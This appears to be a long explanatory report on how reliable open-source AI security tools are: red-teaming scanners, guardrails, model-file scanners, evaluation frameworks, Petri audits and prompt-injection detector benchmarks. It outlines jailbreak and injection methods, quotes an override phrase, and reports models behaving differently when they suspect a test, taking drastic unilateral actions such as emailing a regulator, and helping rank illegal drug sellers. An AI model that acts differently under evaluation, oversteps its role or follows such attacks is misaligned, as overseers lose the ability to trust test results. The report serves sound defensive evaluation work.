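# Validating open-source AI security tools maintained by volunteers and companies

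## What are open-source AI security tools, and who maintains them?

Open-source AI security tools are programs that look for weaknesses in AI models, filter what goes into and comes out of them, or search model files for malicious code. Their licences let anyone run, read, alter and pass on the source code, usually free of charge. Their users include government testers, academic researchers and companies that build products on language models. Some tools depend on one person, while others are backed by a chip maker or a government institute. The accuracy figures often come from the makers, so a user who wants to know whether a tool works first has to find out what its output means, who can change its code and how that code gets onto the user's machine.

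### Four kinds of tool

A red-teaming scanner sends many attack prompts to a model and reports which ones worked. One such scanner, NVIDIA's *garak*, has more than 190 "probes", each a set of prompts aimed at one weakness. Some probes try jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its safety rules. Others try prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a text hijack the model that reads it. The user chooses a model or a finished application to test, and garak sends it each prompt five times by default, because a model's replies vary.

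An evaluator then decides whether each attack worked. garak splits this job between "detectors", which score each reply, and a separate component that determines which scores pass. In garak, the term "evaluator" refers only to the second component. Some detectors only match words. The paper *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes one that searches replies for strings such as "successfully jailbroken" after a prompt has told the model to play a character who can "do anything now". Other detectors are classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. By default, according to garak's *Scan evaluation* guide, a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hit.

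garak prints a row of figures for each probe and detector. A result of 840/840 means that all 840 replies looked acceptable. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the evaluator counts as successful, and it can be counted in more than one way. If five prompts are each sent five times and each works once, the attack success rate over all 25 replies is 20%. But an attacker can keep trying, so garak also prints hit@5, which is 100% in this case because every prompt worked at least once in five tries. garak's *Reporting* guide explains that a jailbreak counts as working even if it succeeds on only one reply in five.

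Such a figure applies only to the prompts, target and evaluator used in the test. In garak's *FAQ*, the developers answer "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, because the probes share no common scale and their scores cannot be compared with one another. Giskard, which makes a different scanner, warns its users that a scan that finds nothing does not show that an AI agent is safe.

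A guardrail works later, while the system is in use, checking a model's inputs or outputs and blocking some of them. Guardrails AI is a Python framework of this kind, built by a company of the same name. Developers choose ready-made checks, called validators, and put them between the user and the model. Each validator passes or fails a piece of text, and the developer decides what happens after a fail. In the framework's own example, one validator looks for the names of competitors (Apple, Microsoft and Google) and another for toxic language. "An apple a day keeps a doctor away" passes both, while "Shut the hell up! Apple just released a new iPhone" fails both. The toxicity validator passes text if a classifier scores it on the safe side of a threshold the developer sets, which is 0.5 in this example. A stricter threshold misses fewer insults but raises more false alarms. Prompt-injection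 detectors are also guardrails, and they classify whether text contains instructions meant to hijack a model. One example is Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Turing Post includes in an undated list of eleven open tools.

Model-file scanners look for harmful code that could run when a model is loaded. Many models come as "pickle" files, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file is in effect a small program for rebuilding the object, and loading it can make Python import and call other functions, including harmful ones. The format is unsafe by design, yet most model file formats still use it, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), in which the security firm presents its own tool. PickleScan, which its Python Package Index page describes as a "security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions", can scan a file, a folder,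 a web address or a named model on the sharing site Hugging Face. It prints the suspicious imports it finds, such as a call to `eval`, which runs any text as code. It also returns a number that other programs can read, which is 0 if nothing matched what it looks for, 1 if it found malware and 2 if the scan failed. An automated system that blocks files only when the result is 1 would therefore let through any file that PickleScan failed to scan.

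Evaluation frameworks provide parts from which testers build their own evaluations. garak comes with its own attacks and ways of judging the responses, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* provides three kinds of component. A dataset holds inputs and the answers the tester wants. For a safety test, the inputs might be requests that a model ought to refuse. "Solvers" are the steps that put each input to the model, perhaps with a request to reason aloud or to criticise its own first answer. A scorer, Inspect's name for the evaluator, marks the result. The institute's beginner's example tests whether a model can keep track of other people's beliefs by asking where people in a short story will look for an object that somebody has moved. A language model marks the answers because they can be wordy. Inspect produces a score and a log in which the tester can read individual samples.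 The score applies to the combination of model, solvers and scorer, so the same model may score differently with other solvers.

### How a change becomes a release

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, a shared folder that stores the full history of every file, most often on the website GitHub. Anyone who proposes a change is a contributor, whether a volunteer or a company's employee. The contributor edits a copy of the code and submits the changes as a pull request. Automatic tests may run on it. A maintainer, a person with the right to accept changes and publish releases, reads the request and then merges it into the main code, asks for more work or rejects it. In small projects, the maintainer may both write and merge a change.

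Most users do not run merged code until a maintainer releases it. The maintainer raises the version number, builds the code into a package and uploads it to an index, which for Python is PyPI. Users can then install it with one command. According to PickleScan's release notes, collected by the dependency-checking service Safety CLI, version 0.0.16 included pull request 27, from a first-time contributor, and version 0.0.24 included pull request 39, in which the maintainer improved the scanner's handling of password-protected zip files. To publish a PickleScan release, the maintainer edits the version number in one file and creates a release on GitHub, and an automatic workflow then builds and uploads the package. The project's instructions also explain how to build and upload the package manually from a personal computer.

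The manual route shows that the package users install is separate from the repository reviewers read, so anyone who gains upload rights can publish a file that no reviewer has seen. PyPI can display "provenance", a verifiable record of how a file was built or published, but the files of garak 0.18.0 have none. A user can confirm with a checksum that the download matches what somebody uploaded, but cannot confirm from PyPI alone that the upload matches the public code. PyPI does not inspect packages as an auditor would, and its operators state that they "cannot guarantee the quality, security or suitability of any given package".

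One tool can also consist of several packages. Since version 0.11, Guardrails AI has distributed each validator as its own package on PyPI, so a team using four validators depends on at least five packages, each with its own releases. Guardrails AI was due to close its old private registry on 6 August 2026, along with the servers that ran some validators' models for users.

### Who controls a project

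Control over a project means the power to merge code changes and publish releases. A few volunteers, one company, or several organisations together may hold that power.

PickleScan comes close to being a volunteer project. DepScope's *picklescan* entry, last updated in March 2026, lists one maintainer and about 17,500 downloads a week, and the repository belongs to an individual's account. DepScope does not record whether an employer pays for any of the maintainer's time. The project appears active, since piwheels' *picklescan* listing dates versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.4 between 9 January and 2 March 2026. However, releases may stop if the maintainer changes jobs or loses interest.

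garak has moved from an individual towards a company. The copyright notice still carries the name of Leon Derczynski and the year 2023, and the code later went from Derczynski's own GitHub account to NVIDIA's. Derczynski is now a principal research scientist at the company and heads the project there, according to NVIDIA's *Leon Derczynski* profile. The project's website, NVIDIA's *garak*, promises that NVIDIA will go on backing the tool and credits updates to both the company and "the community". Outsiders can write probes and send them in, but the repository they send them to is NVIDIA's.

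Guardrails AI was also a one-company project, but its future maintenance is now less clear. Harvey (2026), which sells AI agents for legal work, announced on 9 September that it had bought the company and that the team would immediately start work on Harvey's own projects. Harvey reports that the framework has more than 250,000 downloads a month but does not name anyone to maintain the open-source code.

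When several organisations share a project, they often place it under a foundation, a non-profit body that holds the name and the accounts while representatives of the members settle disputes. Several organisations work on Inspect, but it has no foundation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created it in 2024. The current guide to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* credits its development to both the institute and Meridian Labs, where Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is now a founder. In a statement published by the institute, Allaire mentions contributions from hundreds of users. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has built its own platform on Inspect and sends changes back. The project index Ecosyste.ms records that the repository belongs to a UK government account, so this shared development depends on the owner's consent. Work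 continues at a fast pace, and the institute's *Changelog* lists version 0.3.287 on 31 October 2026.

*Inspect Evals*, a companion library of ready-made tests, has a different maintainer, the London non-profit Generality Labs. It accepts pull requests only from contributors it has already approved, but anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. An open licence lets people copy and change the code for themselves but doesn't require the maintainer to accept their changes.

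### Counting a tool's mistakes

Most of these tools sort things into two groups, and they can be wrong in two ways. In an invented example, a prompt-injection detector checks 1,000 texts that people have already labelled.

| | Really an attack | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags it | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Tool lets it through | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items the tool flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall is one minus the false-negative rate, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

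Makers often quote a single figure, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here it is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 ÷ (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so high recall alone does not produce a high F1. The score does not count the 855 harmless texts that the tool correctly let through.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters, such as a tool and a person, agree beyond chance. In the table, the tool and the people agree on 935 texts, or 93.5%. The tool flags 12.5% of texts and the people flag 10%, so they would agree on 80% of texts if both flagged at random at those rates. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.935 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80), or about 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A tool that flagged nothing would agree with the people on 90%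 of the texts but have a kappa of 0.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common attacks are. If the same detector, with the same two error rates, checks 100,000 texts of which 100 are attacks, it still catches 80 attacks but also flags 4,995 harmless texts. Its precision drops to 1.6% and its F1 to about 0.03. A maker who tests on a set in which half the items are attacks can therefore publish an excellent F1 for a tool that would give users far more false alarms than real ones where attacks are rare.

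Errors of this kind also distort a red-teaming scanner's results. If the table showed 1,000 replies from a model, 100 of which actually complied with the attacker's prompt, the evaluator would count 125 and report an attack success rate of 12.5% instead of 10%. A model that never complied would still score 5%. By default, garak prints a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation, around its rates when it has at least 30 results. The interval accounts for the detector's errors where garak has figures for them. Otherwise, the calculation treats the detector as perfect.

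### Three separate questions

Validating a tool means checking whether it detects what its makers promise, whether its code is safe to run, and whether someone will maintain it. Each check needs its own evidence. Checking detection requires a test on labelled examples like those in the table. Safety depends on the code and on everyone who can publish it. Maintenance depends on people's time and their employers' plans, and it matters more for AI security than for much other software because new attacks keep appearing. Derczynski and colleagues point out that developers also keep updating the models under attack, so a prompt that worked last month may fail today.

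DepScope rates PickleScan "safe to use", with 69 points out of 100 based on maintenance, popularity, security, maturity and community. The score doesn't cover whether PickleScan catches malicious models, which is the reason to install it.

LLM Guard, a set of input and output filters from the company Protect AI, is no longer maintained, so nobody is updating it to detect newer attacks. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, development slowed, and the owners archived the repository in July 2026, according to Ben, who writes for the vendor Grepture. The last release was in May 2025, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*. Turing Post's list still recommends the tool without mentioning that it has been archived.

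In 2026, Guardrails AI had two problems that testing the accuracy of its toxic-language validator could not have predicted. On 11 May, an attacker uploaded a malicious version of the framework to PyPI, which researchers spotted within about two hours, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*. A team that had tested the validator on its own messages in April and was satisfied with the error rates could still have let the attacker in by updating that evening, with no change in its test results. Four months later, the developers left to work on Harvey's projects.

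## Can the verdict of a tool that tests AI models be trusted?

A red-teaming scanner may send a model thousands of prompts, but most people who use the result see a percentage instead of the replies behind it. That percentage can be wrong even if the attacks are good and the log is complete, because software decides which replies count as successful attacks. Newer tools that score a model's general behaviour have the same weakness. Researchers who compared automatic verdicts with human ones have found errors large enough to change which of two models looks safer.

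### From attack prompt to attack success rate

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes the design that scanners share as a collection of attackers, each paired with an evaluator. The attacker's prompt either comes from a fixed list or is written by a second language model during the scan. The evaluator then gives a verdict on the target model's reply, using word matches, a classifier or a language model. A language model evaluator reads the reply alongside the attack prompt and a description of what counts as a failure. The scanner then adds up the verdicts and produces a report.

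garak keeps a full log with one record per prompt, including the reply and the detector's result, and a shorter "hitlog" of the replies it counted as failures, as Derczynski and colleagues explain. Someone who checks only the hitlog can find false alarms there. The attacks that the detector missed are in the full log, among the replies that passed.

The evaluator's errors carry over into the attack success rate in a predictable way:

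reported rate = (true rate × recall) + ((1 − true rate) × false-positive rate)

An evaluator with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% reports an attack success rate of 12.5% for a model that gives in to 10% of attacks, and 50% for a model that gives in to 60%. This shrinks a sixfold difference between the models to a fourfold one. The two errors cancel out at a true rate of 20%. Models with a lower true rate look weaker than they are, and models with a higher one look stronger.

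### Four scanners in 2024

In the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research ran four scanners against four language models: Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The scanners were garak, Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval, which focuses on insecure and malicious code. They used about 5,000 prompts, labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand, and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts.

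The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%. This was garak's result on Command R for a group of attacks that exploit a model's biases or get it to continue an offensive text. garak rated 23% of these attacks as successful, with a margin of error of 26 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. For jailbreaks, garak's margins were smaller, from about 11 to 17 points depending on the model.

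The labelled examples show how evaluators make mistakes. One reply said the model was "able and willing to make unethical content", and a word-matching evaluator counted "unethical" as a sign of refusal. Another searched for "ANTI-DAN:" and passed a jailbroken reply that omitted the colon. Evaluators that used language models made different mistakes. One attack asked for two answers, the first a normal refusal and the second free of restrictions. The model complied, and its second answer explained how to hide one's tracks online. The evaluator identified the harmful part but counted the attack as failed because the reply also contained a refusal. In a Giskard test, the target correctly refused to explain how to hack a school's computers. The evaluator marked the refusal as a failure because Giskard had generated a requirement that the assistant offer users a way to report problems.

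The scanners also reported very different jailbreak rates for GPT-4o: 55% for garak, 49% for CyberSecEval, 9% for PyRIT and 8% for Giskard. Each scanner used its own attacks as well as its own evaluator, so these figures cannot show how much of the gap came from the evaluators.

Some details of this study call for caution. Brokman and colleagues labelled only replies with a clear outcome and left out the ambiguous ones, which are probably the hardest for evaluators. They also rated PyRIT's evaluators as the most reliable, but the table behind that ranking looks odd. It lists a margin of error of 0.01% for PyRIT on jailbreaks of one model, although the researchers labelled only 120 of its single-step prompts, and one mistake in 120 would be 0.8%. Perhaps some cells hold fractions instead of percentages, in which case PyRIT's lead could disappear.

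The error rates are for the 2024 versions and shouldn't be quoted for current ones. garak has moved from version 0.9 to 0.18, and its confidence intervals can now account for known detector errors. The way the tools reach a verdict seems to have changed less. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) still describes garak and PyRIT as leaving the verdict to "generic single-judge scorers".

### What counts as a successful attack?

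Some disagreements between an evaluator and a person come from plain mistakes, such as a missing colon, and others from different definitions of a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examines both causes. It first reviews 76 red-teaming papers from the main conferences, 66 of which report an attack success rate. Only five of the papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on whichever classifier or language model they used as a judge.

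The researchers then kept the replies fixed and changed only the evaluator. They sent 520 harmful requests to two older open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using two attacks, which produced 2,080 replies. The first attack, called GCG, adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The second removes the signal inside the model that leads it to refuse. The first author labelled the 1,040 replies from GCG and counted 48 successes, or 4.2% of Llama-2's replies and 5.0% of Llama-3's.

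Eight evaluators judged the same replies. One was a list of refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different prompts. The success rate they gave the GCG attack ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Their agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from .21 for OpenAI's moderation service to .81 for a GPT-4o prompt that spelled out its criteria and asked for a yes or no. All eight counted 918 replies as failures and 10 as successes. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

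In one of the disputed replies, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story in which pirates demand a victim's underwear. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's service flagged the story for violence. The HarmBench classifier, which checks whether a reply is a clear instance of what the attacker asked for, treated it as parody.

Even a single evaluator can produce different success rates, depending on the cutoff for success. With one prompt, GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5. GCG succeeded 4.6% of the time if a rating of 3 or more counted as a success, but 1.3% of the time if only a 5 counted, as in some of the reviewed papers. The stricter cutoff also lowered kappa from .65 to .31. The cutoff mattered much less with a different prompt, which used a scale from 0 to 10, because GPT-4o mostly gave scores near the two ends.

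Two evaluators gave opposite results for which model was weaker. Success rates were 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3 by the HarmBench classifier's count, but 3.5% and 7.7% by that of OpenAI's service. The human labels show almost no difference between the models. Only the gap in OpenAI's figures remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and that gap came largely from errors. The service receives only the reply, not the request, and it flagged 32 Llama-3 replies that the phrase list identified as refusals, most of them to requests for help with bombs or other weapons.

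The HarmBench classifier erred differently, missing 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3 but only 5 of the 22 on Llama-2. Of the 16 it missed on Llama-3, 14 involved requests for misinformation such as fake news and fake reviews. Its recall was 38% on Llama-3 and 77% on Llama-2. This gap rules out, here, the defense people sometimes make of an imperfect evaluator, that its errors affect every model equally and so leave the ranking intact.

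Many of the disagreements arise because a single verdict covers both whether the model did what the attacker asked and whether the result could cause harm. Word matching tests neither directly, since it only looks for signs of refusal. Llama Guard 3 checks whether the text is unsafe. The first author's rule depended on the request. For weapons or hacking, a reply that gave steps counted as a successful attack even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the reply had to be capable of doing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. In one case, the model agreed to a bomb-making request but then supplied a sauce recipe, which the author marked as a failed attack.

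Whether a strict or a lenient rule is better depends on what the tester wants to know. A developer checking whether safety training holds up has reason to count any compliance as a failure, because a model that gives useless instructions today may give working ones on the next attempt. Someone estimating real danger needs the stricter rule. The choice still matters with recent models. Shen and colleagues judged the same attacks on six of them and got success rates of 97.6–100% under a lenient rule and 66.7–78.6% when a reply had to contain complete, usable detail.

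Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. After interviewing 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, they argue that testers construct harmfulness through their choice of prompts, categories and measures, rather than discovering it as a fixed property. The two studies share their leading authors, so the second is not independent support for the first. The argument also has a limit, because no reasonable definition of harm would count a refusal to build a bomb as a successful attack. Some evaluators are wrong, and a published definition of harm would make them easier to identify.

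The first author alone assigned the labels in the evaluator comparison and wrote the rule after a trial run. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as a reference point, not the truth. They note that an annotator who can program can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. The choice of annotators can matter a great deal. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports that the correlation between language-model judges and a panel of three experts reached 0.550, while the correlation with five crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053. Wan and colleagues also used only English requests from one dataset, two small models and one judge model, and their results rest on just 48 successes.

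### Two evaluators, two kinds of user

In the published counts, word matching missed 7 of the 48 successes and produced 27 false alarms, while the HarmBench classifier missed 21 and produced 6 false alarms.

| | Word matching | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Successes found | 41 | 27 |
| Successes missed | 7 | 21 |
| False alarms | 27 | 6 |
| Precision | 41 of 68 (60%) | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Recall | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) |
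| Reported success rate | 6.5% | 3.2% |

Word matching is the better choice for a team that is looking for weaknesses before a release and has time to read what the scanner flags. The team would read 68 replies and find 41 real problems. The HarmBench classifier suits someone who needs to avoid false alarms, for example because an engineer has to investigate each alarm or because the tester will present it to a supplier as proof of a fault. Anyone who only wants the percentage should be wary of both tools, because their results differ from the 4.6% given by the human labels.

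A tool can report the correct percentage even when it misjudges individual replies. The GPT-4o prompt with the 1-to-5 scale missed 16 successes and raised 16 false alarms. These errors cancelled out, so it reported the correct figure of 4.6%, but a third of the replies it flagged were false alarms.

These error rates also don't carry over from one attack to another. By the formula above, a reported rate must lie between the evaluator's false-positive rate and its recall. For the HarmBench classifier, those were 0.6% and 56% with GCG. Yet the classifier counted the attack on the models' refusal signal as successful about 90% of the time, so at least one of those two rates must have been very different for that attack. Nobody labelled those replies, so it's impossible to tell which. An evaluator's accuracy needs to be checked again when the attack or the model changes, and an organisation can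 do this on its own sample.

### The case for automated evaluators

The main argument for automatic verdicts is the number of replies to be judged. A single garak probe can send thousands of prompts, which is why Derczynski and colleagues call automatic detection "incredibly important". Even Wan and colleagues, who set out to examine automated evaluators, labelled only half of their 2,080 replies by hand. A team that relied only on human readers would have to test fewer attacks or test less often, and so would miss weaknesses.

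Automatic evaluations are also easier to repeat. A phrase list gives the same verdict on the same reply every time, and anyone can inspect it. The list that Wan and colleagues used contains 37 phrases, including "never" and "is not", so a reader can see why it would mistake some harmful replies for refusals. Language-model judges are less transparent, and a company can update or withdraw the model behind one. Repeating a test therefore requires the judge's exact version, prompt and cutoff.

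For large differences, the choice of evaluator may not matter much. Removing the refusal signal outperformed GCG by 58 to 91 percentage points under all eight evaluators. Automatic verdicts can also help people choose which replies to read. Of the 1,040 GCG replies, 122 were flagged by at least one evaluator. Llama Guard 3 alone missed only three of the 48 successes, so a person who read those 122 replies would have found at least 45. That is much less work than reading all 1,040, although running eight evaluators also takes resources.

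Automated evaluation fails when it measures the wrong thing. Wan and colleagues also tried a classifier built to detect toxic language. It flagged three of the 1,040 replies and none of the 48 successes, because harmful instructions are usually polite.

### Petri and the problem of test awareness

Petri tests AI models for worrying behaviour in general, such as deception, flattery or help with harmful requests. The AI company Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to the non-profit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

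An audit starts with a short instruction, such as one telling an "auditor" model to play a user at the start of a manic episode and see whether the target model supports the user's destructive plans. The auditor invents the details, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. A judge model then reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of about forty behaviours. Anthropic designed the judge to pick out the most worrying conversations for people to read, not to deliver a final verdict.

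Petri's scores are hard to interpret as absolute rates. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that they depend on how many of the instructions could provoke a given behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. For that release, two auditors each worked through 181 instructions for every model, and three judges scored each conversation, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per model. Repeating the judging reduces chance variation but does not correct mistakes that all the judges share.

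People have checked automatic verdicts on Petri audits in at least two studies. The first, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), used a modified Petri to test whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, wrote their own instructions for the model that graded the conversations. This grader flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. Reviewers read a subset of those and found that all were false alarms, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for doing a task less than perfectly. A team that trusted the grader would have reported sabotage by models that had probably misunderstood the scenario. Because the review covered only flagged conversations, it cannot show how much sabotage the grader missed.

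The second check tested how well Petri's own judge scored how openly the target had shown that it knew it was in a test. For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), one author rated 65 conversations on the same 1-to-10 scale. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the judge, Petri's default method ranked the conversations much as the author did, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but scored them about one point lower on average. The correlation rose to 0.82 when the judge scored one behaviour at a time instead of all at once. The choice of judge model mattered more, as GPT-5.4 with the default method had a correlation of only 0.16 and scored almost three points lower than the author did.

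This evidence is useful but narrow. At least one judge had already flagged each of the 65 conversations, so the comparison gives no information about cases that all the judges missed. The author did not know which model was under test in most of the conversations, but saw the judges' scores and explanations while rating, which could have pulled the ratings towards theirs. The researchers were not outsiders either, since one works for Anthropic, which supplied most of the computing power, and another works at Meridian Labs. They state that they did not validate Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour in general, which would probably matter most in a safety assessment.

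SiliconANGLE (2025) reported another criticism, that the judges are often built on the same models that Petri tests and may share their biases. Using judges from several companies helps, but they may disagree. Ahlqvist and colleagues had Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol score audits of an older Claude model, Opus 4.8. On one of the forty behaviours, putting a user's wishes above the operator's instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a score of 5 or more 17 times, while Opus 5 never gave more than 4. Without human ratings for that behaviour, it is impossible to tell whether Opus 5 was too lenient towards another Claude model or GPT-5.6 Sol was too severe.

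Even a perfect judge can give a misleading verdict, because a target that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Models often voice this suspicion. In the sabotage study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. These figures are lower bounds on suspicion, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more believable and cut the rate of voiced suspicion on Claude models by a median of 47%. Misbehaviour stayed at broadly similar levels for most models. Some took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, probably because Anthropic had made the temptations less obvious and the models overlooked them.

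Ahlqvist and colleagues went further by having a copy of the target model criticise the auditor's drafts and choose the one that looked most like real use. Concerning behaviour then rose for two Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. In one scenario the target was a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. Every model refused when the auditor said so openly, but when the instructions read like those of an ordinary shop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers before it stopped itself. GPT-5.5 refused in both versions. Its worrying scores in the original audits came largely from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, that it took under heavy pressure in contrived emergencies. The realistic audits left those emergencies out.

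Unrealistic tests can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. It is unclear how much of the change in the experiment came from lower suspicion, because the new method also altered the scenarios. The models could still tell the audits from real use in most cases. When Ahlqvist and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.6 an audit next to a record of real use, it picked the audit as more realistic 26% of the time, up from 10% with ordinary Petri. For Opus 4.8, the figure rose from 2% to 7%. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the audit about 50% of the time.

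## Do prompt-injection detectors and other guardrails perform as their makers say?

A guardrail error lets an attack through or blocks a legitimate request, whereas an error in a scanner's evaluator makes a report inaccurate. Makers of open prompt-injection detectors publish accuracy and recall figures above 95%. When outside researchers ran the same detectors on other text, recall ranged from under 1% to 99%, and some detectors flagged most of the harmless text.

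### From text to score to block

Most open detectors are classifiers built on small language models. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns them into two numbers, one for "injection" and one for "harmless". A standard formula converts the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^(injection) ÷ (e^(injection) + e^(harmless))

If the model gives 2 for injection and 0 for harmless, the score is 0.88. The application blocks the text if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so researchers often compare detectors by setting each one's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless texts, then measuring how many attacks it catches.

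A score of 0.88 means an 88% chance of an attack only if about 88% of texts with such scores really are attacks. That match can fail when the texts change.

### The figures on the model cards

Makers usually publish their results on a model card, the page that accompanies a model on Hugging Face. The card for Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* gives an F1 of 99.93% on the company's own evaluation data and 95.49% on 20,000 prompts from unnamed datasets that were not used in training. The card for deepset's *deberta-v3-base-injection* gives an accuracy of 99.14%. Deepset's announcement of the model said it made only one mistake on the test set, so the set must have held about 116 prompts. A second mistake would have lowered the accuracy to 98.3%.

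Meta reports that *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* achieves 97.5% recall at a 1% false-positive rate on a private set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Meta says it built this set from different datasets than the training data, but nobody outside the company can confirm that, check the labels or see how hard the harmless prompts were. Their difficulty matters because a 1% false-positive rate is much easier to reach on recipes and small talk than on questions about computer security.

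The private set is still useful for comparing Meta's own versions. Version 1 caught only 21.2% of the attacks at the same false-positive rate. The improvement looks minor on a more common measure, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, which was 0.987 for version 1 and 0.998 for version 2. In its guide to *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta tells developers to switch, but the download counter of the old model, *Prompt Guard 86M*, stood at about 4.5 million in September 2026.

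High scores are easy to get when the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. The maker of *Prompt Injection Guard*, a one-person portfolio project, reports an F1 of 0.996 after 28 minutes of training. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's survey of published detector results, found that most include F1 or recall and that the false-positive rate is reported least often.

Some makers publish less flattering results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that the open-source detector prompt-shield scored no higher than 35–45% on subtle planted instructions in three outside benchmarks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) discloses that its model's training data included part of a test set. Removing the affected category lowered recall from 0.806 to 0.784.

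### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim (2026), of Kookmin University in Seoul, designed *PIDS-Bench* so that others could repeat the test. They collected 40,479 labelled prompts, froze the files and published checksums that would reveal any later change. They also fixed each detector's threshold before running the harder tests.

The ordinary test has 3,918 prompts from the same sources as the training data. Five more sets stress the detectors. The most important contains 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Of these, 872 come from public collections of conversations and instructions, and 600 are the researchers' own. The other four sets cover obfuscated attacks, specialist subjects such as law and programming, unusual formats, and a balanced mix of attack types.

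Shire and Kim trained three of the seven detectors themselves, five times each. One counts words and word pairs, and the other two adapt the language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The DeBERTa detector did best on the ordinary test, with an F1 of 0.988 and a false-positive rate of 1.2%, but it flagged 31.4% of the harmless prompts from public sources. The DistilBERT detector, with an F1 of 0.983, flagged 46.1% of them, and the word-counting detector flagged 46.2%.

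The researchers then tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps, looking for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of those public prompts. No threshold met both requirements for any of the three detectors. The lowest average false-positive rates that kept F1 at 0.95 or more were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for word counting and 27.7% for DistilBERT. In the DeBERTa run they examined, 32.1% of the attack-like harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would have removed very few false positives.

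More training reduced DeBERTa's false positives almost exclusively on prompts that resembled the new training data. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts about security, written in the same style as their own 600 test prompts. The false-positive rate on those 600 fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the public prompts it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. A maker that tested only on its own prompts could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

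Such errors can arise when a detector relies on individual words. The word-counting detector gives high weight to words such as "disregard", "system" and "instructions", so it gave a score of 0.72 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. The neural detectors may have learned similar shortcuts, though the researchers did not test this.

The four released detectors behaved quite differently from the three that Shire and Kim trained, and from one another. These are their results at the default settings:

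| Released detector | F1, ordinary test | Recall, ordinary test | Harmless public prompts flagged | Harmless researcher-written prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 0.904 | 85.8% | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| deepset (called DeBERTa-PI in the paper) | 0.804 | 94.4% | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 36.9% | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 42.0% | 23.7% | 9.7% |

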